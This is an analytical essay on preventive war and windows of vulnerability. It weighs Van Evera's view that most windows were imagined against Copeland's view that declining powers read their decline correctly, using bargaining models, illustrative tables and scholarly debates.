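# Whether states that fought to close windows of vulnerability had misjudged their own decline

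## What a window of vulnerability is and how a state can misjudge one

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is, or believes it is, about to become weaker than a rival and exposed to attack or coercion. A state that sees such a period coming may decide to fight at once, while its odds are still good, rather than wait until the rival has outgrown it. Scholars call such a war a preventive war, because the state fights now to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. The idea goes back at least to Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. More recently, the leaders of Japan in 1904 and 1941, Germany in 1914 and Israel in 1956 reasoned this way, at least in part.

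Scholars disagree about how much of history this explains. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The political scientist James Fearon quotes this claim with some sympathy in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Jack Levy is more guarded in *Preventive War*. He can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war, and he uses the term "preventive war" only for wars in which that motive was the main cause.

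Scholars disagree about whether the leaders had read their situation correctly. Stephen Van Evera, in his 2018 lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, judges windows to be "common in perception, rare in reality". Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that declining great powers mostly read the trend correctly. Even a state that is right about its decline can be badly wrong to think that fighting is a sound response to it.

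### Kinds of window

Decline here means relative decline, so a state whose army and economy are growing is still declining if its rival's are growing faster. A state has a window of opportunity while it holds a military or diplomatic advantage that it expects to lose. The window of vulnerability is the period of weakness it expects afterwards. Most preventive wars involve both, because fear of the later weakness makes the current advantage look worth using.

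Van Evera sorts windows by their cause. One state may build up its forces faster than another. Its economy may also grow faster, which adds to its potential power, meaning the population, resources and industry from which it can build military strength later. Or states may change sides, so that a rival grows stronger by gaining an ally even if its own forces stay the same. He also distinguishes tactical windows, which are roughly the short ones, from strategic windows, which are longer.

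Levy also distinguishes gradual shifts in power, which show up in counts of troops or industrial output, from sudden ones, such as when a railway opens, a large arms shipment arrives or a rival builds a nuclear weapon. The standard statistical indices of national power mostly miss the sudden shifts. Leaders may also focus on different parts of the same shift. When Germany was rearming in the mid-1930s, France most feared the growth of its army and Britain the threat from its air force.

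Preventive war differs from preemptive war, which leaders start because they think an enemy attack is imminent and that striking first will help. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive, while its 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive because the danger was years away. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and many analysts confused the two in the 2000s, which mattered because prevention is controversial in a way that preemption is not.

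### What makes the motive strong

Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, ties the strength of the preventive motive to four expectations:

- how fast the state's military position is declining;
- how far behind the rival it will end up;
- how likely a later war is;
- how likely the state is to win a war now, at an acceptable cost.

Leaders' appetite for risk, the influence of the military over policy and political insecurity at home also affect it.

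All four items on the list are forecasts, so there is much room for error. A general staff may have a good count of a rival's divisions today, but it can't know how many there will be in five years, and it is even harder to judge how likely the rival is to want to use them. Levy's later essay describes one way leaders can go wrong, which is to use the speed of a rival's rise as a guide when they can't tell how far it will rise. This is reasonable when information is poor, but a rival that is rearming quickly from a low base, or rushing through a programme that will end in three years, can look just like one that will keep growing indefinitely.

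Sometimes each side thinks it is the one in decline. Levy suggests the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as a possible case, because France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Two states can't both be falling behind each other on the same measure, so either at least one of them misjudged the trend or they were using different measures.

### Why the two sides do not strike a bargain

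Why the states fight instead of coming to terms still needs explaining. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is always some division of what they are quarrelling over that would leave both better off than fighting for it. Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so the declining state has little reason to rely on its promises today, even if they are sincere. Once the rising state is stronger, it can ask for more, no court will hold it to the old terms, and the other state will have to give way.

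In Fearon's argument, a declining state can go to war without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Conquering Saudi Arabia as well would have given Iraq great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though Iraq would not have gone on to invade it. Neither state has to be mistaken, since the two can end up at war in his model even though both know the balance of power and understand each other's motives perfectly.

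Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down, which is that the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting. A more destructive war makes the surplus larger, so power has to shift further and faster before fighting makes sense.

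A stripped-down version with two periods shows how the pieces fit. The numbers are illustrative and measure no real war.

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now and p2 if it fought later. From the period of the war onward, the winner takes the whole prize and the declining state's payoff is reduced by c per period. Its expected payoff from fighting now is therefore 2(p1 − c).

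For peace, work backwards. In the second period the rising state is stronger and offers only as much as the declining state could get by fighting, which is p2 − c. In the first period the most that the rising state can possibly hand over is the entire prize, 1. So peace is worth at most 1 + (p2 − c). War beats even this most generous peace when

p1 − p2 > (1 − p1) + c.

The left side is the size of the decline. The right side is the risk of losing now plus the cost of fighting. With p1 fixed at 0.8:

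| Chance of winning later (p2) | Cost per period (c) | War now | Peace at best | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.55 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.35 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.45 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.30 | 1.35 | Peace |

Suppose the first row is true but leaders believe the second. They expect their chances to fall to 0.4 when they will fall only to 0.6, and this mistake about decline leads them to start a war that leaves them worse off than peace could have. Now suppose the last row is true but leaders believe the third. They judge their decline correctly but start a bad war because they underestimate the damage fighting will do. The two wars could look identical from outside, with the same speeches about a closing window and the same attack.

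A third way leaders can misjudge a window is by overestimating their chance of winning now. In the first row, if they put that chance at 0.85 when it is really 0.8, war looks worth 1.60, more than peace at 1.55. A small error is enough because p1 counts twice, once for each period in which the winner holds the prize. Leaders who believe they face a window also have less time to catch such errors. Van Evera writes that windows cause haste, so states cut negotiations short and one side has no time to warn the other how hard it will fight.

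The model's assumptions favor peace in two ways. "Peace at best" is the most the declining state could get without fighting, and it gets that much only if the rising state concedes it. In the first row, the declining state needs at least 0.95 of the prize in the first period for peace to match war. If both sides lose the same amount by fighting, a rising state that understood the danger would concede that share, because it would get 0.50 in total from the deal and only 0.30 from war. If the rising state refused, the declining state could start a war without having misjudged anything.

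The two-period example also makes war easier to avoid because concessions in one period only have to make up for one period of weakness. Fearon's model has no last period, and war is rational for the declining state when δq2 − q1 > k(1 − δ)². Here q1 and q2 are the *rising* state's chances of winning now and later, k is the declining state's one-off cost of war, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period relative to this one. As δ approaches 1, the cost term approaches zero, so almost any decline makes war rational for very patient states. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, in which case a patient declining state fights when the shift in its chances exceeds d/(1 − d). If war destroys 5 per cent, a shift of a little over 5 percentage points is enough, compared with 25 points in the two-period example with c at 0.05.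 If war destroys 30 per cent, the shift has to exceed about 43 points. So even when leaders judge the trend correctly, their decision depends heavily on their estimate of how much the war will destroy.

In all these versions, both sides can also see the shift coming. A different model is needed for cases such as Iraq in 2003, where a rival may be arming in secret.

### Five questions to put to each war

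Sorting these errors in a real case means asking five things.

1. **Was power shifting?** The rival may have been standing still, or the balance may even have been moving the other way.
2. **Was it shifting as far and as fast as leaders believed?** In the example everything turned on whether p2 was 0.6 or 0.4, and both of those are declines.
3. **Would the rival have exploited the shift?** The model assumes that it takes all it can get. If p2 really is 0.4 but the rival, for whatever reason, would leave the declining state 0.6 of the prize instead of the 0.35 it could enforce, peace is worth up to 1.60 and war is a mistake again.
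4. **Had the state caused the shift itself?** The models of preventive war above take the change in power as given. In practice a state's own policy may have provoked the buildup, alliance or embargo that it then feared, which makes the window a self-created one. The decline is real in such a case, but dropping the policy may have been a cheaper remedy than war.
5. **Could force stop the shift at an acceptable cost?** The model lets the winner keep the prize for good. Levy points out that a rival able to rebuild within a few years may leave the attacker with too little gain to be worth the risk. Put that into the example, so that the rival is back on its old path by the second period, and war now is worth only (p1 − c) + (p2 − c). That is always less than the best available peace, however steep the decline.

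A window is genuine when the shift is real and large, the rival would probably exploit it, and acting now leaves the state better off than waiting. The first two questions concern whether the decline was real. The answers to the third and fourth determine how much the state had to fear and what else it might have done. The fifth concerns whether fighting was a sound response.

A state can lose a preventive war even if its leaders judged its decline correctly. In the second row of the table, leaders who have every number right still lose one war in five. Levy describes both preventive war and inaction in the face of decline as gambles, and a sensible gamble can fail. Defeat gives some evidence about p1 and c, since the leaders may have overestimated their army or underestimated the costs of war. It gives very little evidence about p2, because the war prevented the future in which the rival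 might have kept growing. Judging p2 requires evidence about the rival from before the war, such as its budgets, its railway plans and what its leaders told one another in private. Victory doesn't show that the decline was real either, since a strong state can beat a rival that was never going to overtake it.

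## The argument that most windows were imagined

In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argues that a window pushes states toward war whether it is real or exists only in leaders' minds, and he tests this with three case studies. He also argues that most windows exist only in leaders' minds, but he supports this with just one paragraph at the end of a chapter, where he judges thirteen windows in a few sentences. The case studies are much stronger than that paragraph, but they don't support its conclusion.

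### How a window leads to war

A shift in power gives the declining state a reason to fight soon. It gives the rising state an equally good reason to avoid fighting until later, and a state that wants to put off a war ought to be willing to pay for the delay. So it isn't obvious why windows should make war more likely overall. Van Evera lists seven effects:

1. The declining state starts a preventive war.
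2. A declining state that would prefer peace still takes more risks, since a war now looks less bad than it used to. Officials may also treat a crisis as a test, on the view that a rival willing to fight today would have fought later anyway.
3. The rising state's promises lose value, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Arab leaders in the 1930s held back from a settlement with the Zionists partly because they expected the Zionists to break it once Jewish numbers and power in Palestine had grown.
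4. Both sides come to expect war. In 1914 Russia mobilised early partly because its leaders knew that Germany was considering a preventive attack.
5. The rising state hides its grievances to avoid provoking an attack, so nobody can settle them, or deter it in time.
6. The declining state cuts diplomacy short. The United States hurried into war in 1812 while Napoleon was keeping Britain busy, just as Britain was about to concede the main American demand.
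7. After the shift, the risen state demands privileges to match its new power, and the other refuses because it fears that one concession will lead to more.

Mistrust, expectation of war, concealment and haste are what stop the rising state from buying time with a generous offer.

Van Evera grants that windows sometimes help peace. A declining state may find allies or settle its disputes while it still has leverage, and a rising state may put off a quarrel long enough for the quarrel to fade. He thinks these outcomes are rare. But he draws most of his examples from a survey of wars, which would seldom include quarrels that faded away.

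### What the case studies test

Van Evera tests his theory by looking for the seven effects. The obvious test would be whether wars are more common where power shifts more sharply, but he skips it because measuring the size of windows across history would take a massive effort. If he is right, leaders who see a large window should show more of the effects than other leaders, show more of them as the window opens, and give the window as their reason. They should also want tougher policies than colleagues who think the window is small.

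Van Evera's cases are Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. Japan fits well because, as its leaders came to see a larger window, they moved from limited expansion in Asia to war with a country that had ten times Japan's industrial power. Van Evera finds the competing explanations too weak to account for this shift or for how hastily the leaders decided.

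Van Evera's German case is more ambitious because he uses it to compare windows with ideology as explanations for Hitler's wars. Hitler's writings pointed to conquest in the east. He had no short-term wish to conquer Britain, and he valued defeating France only as a means to expansion elsewhere. Both explanations therefore predict the attack on the Soviet Union, but ideology also predicts the war against the Jews, while windows predict the wars with France, Britain and the United States. Van Evera concludes that windows predict events better in most cases where the two explanations differ.

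Hitler told his generals that Germany could oppose Russia only once it was free in the west, so the attack on France also served his ideological aim. A cautious reading is that Hitler's goal came from his ideology, while windows did much to determine the order and timing of the wars.

The American case partly contradicts Van Evera's argument. Officials grew bolder as American forces grew, but they did not start a preventive war, and he counts this as a failed test.

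None of this shows whether the leaders were right. If Hitler believed that Germany's lead was fading, he would have acted on the belief, and the case would have confirmed the theory, whether or not the belief was true. Van Evera picked the cases partly because leaders in Germany and Japan faced, or thought they faced, very large windows, so they also can't show how common windows are.

Leaders' speeches may not reliably show even what the leaders believed. Levy warns that a state may start a purely aggressive war and then justify it as preventive. Van Evera himself writes that Hitler relied largely on window arguments to win over sceptical generals in 1939. Because Hitler needed to persuade them, he had a reason to exaggerate how soon the window would close.

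Van Evera estimates from the case studies and a wider reading of history that perhaps ten wars would not have started without a window, or a belief in one. They range from the war between Athens and Sparta to Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. The estimate does not separate real windows from false ones.

### The list of verdicts

Van Evera waits until the end of the chapter to assess whether states judged their windows correctly. He writes that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them, because the windows were "nonexistent or too small to exploit with success". The table lists his verdicts beside the fears he describes earlier.

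| Attacker | What it expected to lose by waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1792 | Its position against an Austria that would gain from delay | Too small |
| United States, 1812 | The chance to fight Britain while Napoleon kept it busy | Too small |
| Confederacy, 1861 | Its strength relative to a faster-growing North | Too small |
| France, 1870 | Its lead in weapons over Prussia | Too small |
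| Japan, 1904 | Its edge over growing Russian forces in the Far East | Success |
| Germany, 1914 | The chance to fight before Russia and France finished enlarging their armies | Unreal |
| Germany, 1939 and 1940 | Its lead in arms over Britain and France | Too small |
| Germany, 1941 | The chance to attack while the Soviet army was still weak from Stalin's purges | Too small |
| Japan, 1941 | Its naval lead over the United States, and its oil | Too small |
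| Israel, 1956 | Its position before Egypt gained from a large arms deal | Too small |
| Israel, 1967 | Its position before Arab armies finished gathering | Success |
| United States, 1991 | The chance to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons | Success |

Of the ten failures, he calls only one window unreal. He says that Japan's window in 1941 was large, but not large enough to make using force worthwhile, and that the same was true of the other eight. In those nine cases, the states misjudged whether fighting would be worthwhile, which is the last of the five questions. Copeland could accept all nine judgments and still hold that declining powers read the trend correctly.

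Whether windows are "rare in reality" depends on what counts as one. Van Evera starts the chapter by defining a window as a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. Japan's window in 1941 was real by that definition. It was false only if a window must also make war worth fighting. Van Evera may well be right that real windows are rare under this stricter definition, but that would not show that leaders had imagined their decline.

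Van Evera bases his verdicts, which he introduces with the words "in retrospect", on how the wars turned out. That is a poor test of whether a state had misjudged its decline. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, so anyone drawing up the same list that summer would have counted the attack as a success. Van Evera counts it as a failure because Germany lost the wider war five years later, after it had also attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. Those later decisions provide very little evidence about whether Germany's lead over France and Britain was fading in May 1940. Similarly, American opposition to Israel's attack in 1956 doesn't show that Israel was wrong about Egypt's new weapons.

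The list also leaves out successes that appear elsewhere in the same chapter. It includes France in 1870 but not Prussia, which won that war and whose army chief also wanted to fight before the other side's reforms took effect. Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 is missing too. Van Evera writes that Austria's unfinished military reforms, and a brief chance to fight without interference from other powers, helped draw Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia in both wars, into the war of 1866. Van Evera also quotes Bismarck, however, as calling preventive war "suicide for fear of death".

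One of the three successes is also doubtful, because Levy classes Israel's 1967 attack as preemptive, and Van Evera uses the same war in his previous chapter as an example of the advantage of striking first. The count of ten failures and three successes therefore does not show the rate at which preventive wars fail. It is an even worse measure of how often windows are real, because it leaves out every window that a state let pass. Van Evera himself describes one such case, in which France and Britain held a real but shrinking lead over Germany in the first years of Hitler's rule and neither attacked.

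### Doubts about whether windows cause war

Van Evera cites several sceptics whose doubts are easy to confuse with his own. Richard Ned Lebow's article *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), which asks in its subtitle whether states jump through them, takes what Van Evera calls a "somewhat skeptical" view of the dangers that windows raise. The article questions whether windows lead to war. If a state has a real advantage and never uses it, that counts against window theory, but the window was still real.

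Levy also argues that Lebow's comparison rests more on the opportunities that a favourable military balance gives a state than on the fear of losing that balance. It may therefore be better evidence about unequal power than about changing power. A state can be far stronger than its rival for decades without expecting to decline, in which case it has no preventive motive.

Van Evera also lists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler as sceptics. They suggest that rising states are more likely than declining ones to start a war during a shift in power, but this again does not show whether declining states had judged the shift correctly.

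### Why leaders might see windows that are not there

Van Evera calls the cause of false windows an important puzzle, which he partly explains by how easy leaders think conquest is. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states swings from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can win with less than a 2:1 advantage, the swing is a disaster for the declining state, because it could once have conquered its rival and now its rival can conquer it. If an attacker needs 3:1, neither state can conquer the other before or after the swing. In that case, Van Evera says, there is no window, even though the forces have shifted.

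The force ratio an attacker needs also affects how urgent a trend looks. In another illustrative case, a state has twice its rival's forces, but the rival's grow 10 per cent a year faster. If an attacker needs 1.5:1, the state loses its ability to conquer the rival after about three years, and the rival can conquer it after about eleven and a half. If an attacker needs 3:1, the state could never have conquered its rival, and it stays safe for almost nineteen years. Two general staffs could therefore agree on every figure about the rival's army and still disagree about whether to fight now, because they assumed different ratios.

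In the two-period example, people who wrongly believe conquest is easy misjudge p2, the chance of winning later, even though they have counted the rival's divisions correctly. They probably misjudge p1, the chance of winning now, as well. Van Evera (1998) points out in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that easy conquest also makes it more feasible to overrun a rising state and so stop its rise. A false belief in easy conquest therefore makes the future look worse and war now look better. This may be why he treats imaginary windows and unprofitable ones as one problem.

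It would also explain Van Evera's verdict on 1914. He can accept that the Russian army was growing. But he thinks European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking before the war, and if so, Russia's growth threatened Germany less than its generals believed. The explanation fits Japan in 1941 less well, because a navy that has run out of oil is helpless however hard conquest is.

Fearon has argued that easy conquest should make states more careful, since a war could then end in total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who reasoned this way. A more serious difficulty is that his explanation relies on a belief that also needs explaining. He thinks that easy conquest is rare today but that policymakers often wrongly believe conquest is easy, and in the 1998 article he says the roots of this belief are obscure.

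In his later teaching notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera proposes that armed forces sometimes spread the idea that windows are common and large. They need to justify the money and recruits they ask for, and they know far more about weapons than the civilians they advise. His examples include the British navy in 1898, which saw France rising and wanted to attack while it could, and two American generals of the 1950s, Thomas Power and Nathan Twining. But he concedes that the theory doesn't fit many militaries, perhaps most. American officers, for example, were markedly less hawkish than civilian policymakers from about 1980 to 2003.

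The notes also describe a psychological tendency for governments to underestimate how far they have provoked a rival's hostility, and so to assume that nothing they do could reduce it. When a government's own policy has opened a window, this error makes it unlikely to consider dropping that policy.

### A window checked against the rival's records

There is better evidence that one famous window, the supposed American vulnerability to a Soviet first strike, was imaginary. The Soviet Union deployed new long-range missiles and many more warheads in the 1970s, and American assessments concluded that it was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) checked these assessments against Soviet archival documents. He found that the Americans had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their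 silos, and that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike. The documents also strongly suggest that Soviet leaders never tried to build a force that could, and planned for retaliation instead.

This is much closer to the evidence needed to support Van Evera's verdict. The buildup was real, but it gave the Soviet Union less of an advantage than the Americans feared, and Soviet leaders do not seem to have planned to exploit it as the Americans expected. Podvig could establish this from Soviet records, without having to infer it from the outcome of a war.

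The United States responded to the supposed window largely with its own military buildup, which *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* attributes in large part to the sense of vulnerability. The case shows that a great power's experts can misjudge a window badly and at great expense, but not that the states that went to war had made the same mistake.

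## The argument that declining powers read their decline correctly

Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) sets out his dynamic differentials theory. It concerns major wars, such as the two world wars, which threaten the whole system of great powers. He argues that the state most likely to start one is the great power with the strongest armed forces, once it expects a deep and lasting decline.

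Copeland built his theory against other realists, who explain war mainly by the distribution of power. Some expect a state to attack when it is far ahead of the rest, but this doesn't explain why a strong state stays at peace for years and then attacks. Others, including Organski, expect a rising state to attack as it draws level. Copeland objects that a rising state could win more easily by waiting. He finds that a declining power brought on all seven major wars he counts before 1900, and that Germany began both world wars only after its leaders saw it declining.

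### From decline to war

Copeland separates three kinds of power: a state's current military forces, its current economic output, and the potential power it could draw on later. A state can lead in one kind and trail badly in another. In 1914 Germany had Europe's strongest army, but Russia had three times its population and forty times its land.

Leaders who know where their state trails can judge whether they could stop its decline. If a rival is catching up only because it has been buying more weapons, a state with a larger economy can buy more as well and restore its lead. If the rival has the larger economy, an arms race favours the rival. If the rival also has far more people and largely undeveloped land, even rapid growth at home may not be enough. So a state that is strong in arms but weak in potential power has reason to expect a deep decline that it cannot reverse, and it has only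 a limited time to use its military lead.

Such a state still has choices other than war. Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of student notes whose host does not vouch for them, lists five policies that Copeland considers. From softest to hardest, leaders can accommodate the rival, do nothing, contain it, start a crisis or start a war. They choose whichever gives the state the best chance of survival. That depends on the state's current lead and its expected decline, and also on three further judgments:

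- whether a hard policy could halt the decline;
- how likely that policy is to set off a war that nobody intended;
- how likely the rival is to attack later if it keeps rising.

To illustrate how these judgments work together, suppose the state has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a major war fought now, and the rival has a 40 per cent chance of attacking later. A crisis has a 20 per cent chance of escalating immediately into a major war, which the state would be as likely to survive as one it started deliberately. The first two columns give the state's chance of being destroyed if the rival attacks later.

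| Destroyed if attacked, after waiting | Destroyed if attacked, after a crisis | Survival: wait | Survival: crisis | Survival: war | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.70 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 | Crisis |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Crisis |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 | War |

In the third row the decline is very steep, but a crisis is still better than war because it can halve the danger. War becomes the best choice only in the last row, where the decline is just as steep and a crisis does nothing to stop it. Copeland therefore expects a declining state to turn to containment or a crisis while either might work. In his reading, the United States did so in 1945, when it was by far the stronger power but worried about the Soviet Union's potential for growth.

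The last row also depends on the rival's intentions. If the decline is just as steep but the chance of a later attack is 30 per cent instead of 40, waiting gives a 73 per cent chance of survival and is again the best choice.

In Copeland's theory, the number of great powers also affects when a declining state will risk major war. Where there are several, he expects it to do so only when it has a marked military lead over each of the others, because it may have to fight a coalition, and even if it beats one rival it may end up weaker than the powers that stayed out. Where there are just two, no third power can tip the balance against the attacker, so a declining state may attack when it is only level with its rival, and sometimes when it is behind. His examples of wars between near equals include Sparta against Athens and Carthage against Rome.

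### What "correctly" could mean

In his theory, Copeland claims less about the accuracy of leaders' forecasts than his conclusions suggest. His main variable combines the present balance of military power with the trend leaders *expect*. He assumes that leaders are rational, want security, and can't be sure what other states will want in future. In a later reply to critics, he says he assumes that leaders choose sensibly "given the information available", a standard they can meet and still be wrong about the future.

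The claim that declining powers read their decline correctly could therefore mean any of these:

- **Leaders tracked the real trend.** Power was shifting about as far and as fast as they thought.
- **Leaders reasoned sensibly.** Their forecast was a fair conclusion from the information they had, whether or not it was right.
- **Leaders were right to fight.** War gave their state better prospects than any other policy.

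Most of Copeland's evidence consists of government documents, such as minutes and diaries, in which leaders explain their fears to one another. These documents are good evidence that leaders expected their states to decline and that this expectation affected their choices. They also partly support the claim that the leaders reasoned sensibly, particularly where officials weighed other policies and tried diplomacy first. To establish that claim fully, Copeland would need to show which reports the leaders ignored.

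The documents are much weaker evidence that leaders tracked the real trend. Copeland does use outside measures, but the ones he cites against rival realists mostly show how strong Germany was when it went to war. One study he cites finds that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined, which supports his claim that the attacker was dominant. Checking a forecast of decline requires measuring how quickly that lead was shrinking. Russia's size is a better clue, since it gave Russia room to grow, but size alone doesn't show how much of that growth would come within five or ten years.

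Copeland gives an example of sensible leaders who were wrong. A critic asked why, if states fight to avoid losing trade, Japan had not attacked the United States before world trade collapsed in 1929. Copeland answered that nobody saw the collapse coming, so Japanese leaders in the 1920s reasonably expected trade to grow. This answers the objection, because Japan acted on its expectations. But those expectations were badly mistaken, and the theory works equally well whether expectations are accurate or not.

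Copeland's evidence least supports the claim that leaders were right to fight. He writes that Japan's leaders in 1941 accepted war as the lesser of two evils despite poor odds of victory. A state can rationally take poor odds if peace would be worse, but the leaders' belief that it would be worse doesn't prove they were right. Copeland also allows that leaders might fear a real decline and still rush into preventive war because they give too little weight to the longer term.

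A favourable review in the *American Political Science Review*, *The Origins of Major War* (2001), called Copeland's diagnosis of what causes major wars "substantially correct". That diagnosis could be correct even if many of the leaders had overestimated their decline.

### How trade changes the forecast

Copeland's later books, *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) and *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), add another source of decline. A great power may depend on foreign oil, food or markets, and its leaders may come to expect that other states will cut it off. Under what Copeland calls trade expectations theory, that expectation may lead a state to use force even while trade is high, whereas a state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace even if it trades little now.

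A loss of trade can shift power between two states even if neither buys more weapons. In a simple example, both states start with economies of 100. Trade raises the more dependent state to 110 and the less dependent one to 107. If trade then stops, the more dependent state goes from slightly ahead to well behind, falling to 85 while the other falls to 95. Both end up below 100 because each has come to rely on goods it no longer makes for itself.

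This makes it harder for leaders to predict decline accurately, and harder to check whether they did. In the earlier theory, they had to forecast how a rival's population and resources would turn into power, which happens slowly and partly in public view. In the later theory, they have to forecast a decision that another government may not have made yet and could reverse. The decline is no longer inevitable in the same way, since a trade agreement might prevent it.

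The declining state may also cause the trade cut-off it fears. Copeland describes a spiral in which one state's efforts to secure its supplies alarm its trading partners, who restrict trade and so confirm its fears. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, he accepts that expansion may be self-defeating if it creates the threats it was meant to guard against. Leaders in such a spiral could forecast an embargo perfectly yet fail to see that their own next move would cause it and so create their window of vulnerability.

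### Criticisms and replies

H-Diplo, an online network for diplomatic historians, published a debate (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*) on the first of these books. Several of the objections raised in it apply equally to the original theory.

Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, pointed out that a statistical test of the theory needs a measure of expected trade, which Copeland didn't have. Copeland replied that no accurate measure exists, because nobody surveyed past leaders about their expectations and most of them are now dead. He uses tariffs and similar figures as a rough first check, but thinks scholars must ultimately consult the documents. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what leaders believed. But if the same documents are the only evidence of the decline itself, leaders' forecasts of decline can never be shown to be wrong.

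Documents can also be hard to interpret. In *New Light on 1914?*, a debate on the First World War (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg noted that French and Russian leaders had talked about fighting sooner rather than later, much as the Germans had. If such talk shows decline, both sides were declining. Copeland replied by asking how each government ranked the possible outcomes. A state that thinks war is certain will want to fight while its allies are ready, even if it would rather have peace. Its motive is preventive only if it would choose war over continued peace. By that test, he argues, only Germany had a preventive motive, because France would gladly have waited for Russia to grow stronger.

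This ranking helps separate fear of decline from ordinary preparation for war, but it doesn't show that the fear was justified. In the same debate, the historian Stephen Schuker objected that Germany's leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought their fears did not look unreasonable, but added that better policies might have been available. On his view, one can accept that leaders reasoned sensibly without accepting that they were right to fight.

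Benjamin Fordham, the harshest critic in the 2016 roundtable, objected to Copeland's choice of cases. Copeland had divided great-power history from 1790 to 1991 into forty periods and found that his theory helped to explain 65 per cent of them, or 87 per cent of the thirty in which trade ties mattered. Fordham complained that Copeland never defined a great power and drew the periods unevenly, with eleven for the Cold War and one for all the Napoleonic Wars. He also thought the sample left out quiet relationships, such as the one between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96.

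Copeland answered that he had set out rules for dividing the periods, and that treating the Napoleonic Wars as one case had given his theory several fewer successes. He had also included marginal cases that went against it. If he dropped the two wars between China and Japan, as Fordham's doubts about China's status might require, the share of cases supporting his theory would rise from 26 in 40 to 26 in 38. These are fair answers to the charge that he rigged the count, but they don't fully answer the objection that uneventful cases are missing. Copeland did study the years before each crisis and some rivalries that ended peacefully, but he could still have missed states that declined without a crisis.

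That gap matters more for judging how accurately leaders read decline than for explaining what causes war. Leaders can misjudge decline by failing to notice it. Such leaders leave no anxious memoranda and start no preventive war, so a study that begins with crises will seldom include them. It will also miss leaders who forecast a disaster, did nothing, and found that the disaster never came.

Fordham also thought that Copeland had dismissed domestic politics too easily. Copeland found little sign in the documents that leaders had gone to war because of pressure at home, but domestic politics can also determine which leaders make the decision. Fordham noted that assassinations in Japan had helped to produce a leadership so determined to keep great-power status that it would risk a war many of its members expected to lose. Different leaders might have made a different choice given the same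 oil figures.

Copeland replied that he had tested domestic explanations in every controversial case and had accepted them in several, including the wars of the French Revolution. He thinks domestic forces often contributed to a war but were rarely its main cause. He pointed out that Japan's leaders still disagreed in 1941, and that those who wanted a deal with the United States prevailed through three rounds of talks. This shows that not all of Japan's leaders were eager for war, but it doesn't fully answer Fordham's point, because people who disagree about tactics can share an assumption about what their country must not lose.

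Ideology raises a similar problem. Wei Zongyou (韦宗友), in *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* (2002), a Chinese review of the original book, explains that Copeland wanted causes common to all major wars and so set aside passing or elusive ones. That is sensible for building a general theory but riskier for judging forecasts, since an ideology can lead a government to overrate a rival's hostility or strength. In *Book Review*, a related piece on *A World Safe for Commerce*, the historian Black suggests that Copeland is rightly sceptical of leaders' ideological language but may be too trusting when they speak of the national interest.

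Richard Maass, the third reviewer in the roundtable, doubted that fear of decline can be told apart from a wish to keep growing. Japan wanted to dominate Manchuria, and its leaders could describe anything that stood in the way as a threat to its future position. Copeland assumes that leaders care only about security. He defends such strong assumptions as a way to isolate one cause, and says scholars can relax them when a case doesn't fit. Maass's point still affects how to read the evidence, because a leader who says "we shall fall behind" may mean only that the state won't get as far ahead as it had hoped.

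Copeland makes another strong assumption, that leaders value the future as much as the present. Shea objected that this leaves unclear how far ahead they look. Fearon used a model to show that assuming such patience makes preventive war look much more rational. Shea added that a state cut off from trade could adapt and recover its old output. Copeland replied that a state that returns to its old output of 100 after five years has still declined relative to its neighbours if they have reached 115 or 130. He is right that relative position is what matters here, but how far the neighbours would have grown is also a forecast that needs checking.

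### What would separate Copeland from Van Evera

Much of each man's evidence is compatible with the other's view. Van Evera relies mainly on how the wars ended and Copeland on what leaders wrote, and neither kind of evidence shows how fast power was actually shifting. They disagree less about Japan's decline in 1941 than about what it justified. They disagree more directly about 1914, Copeland's main example, where Van Evera calls the window unreal.

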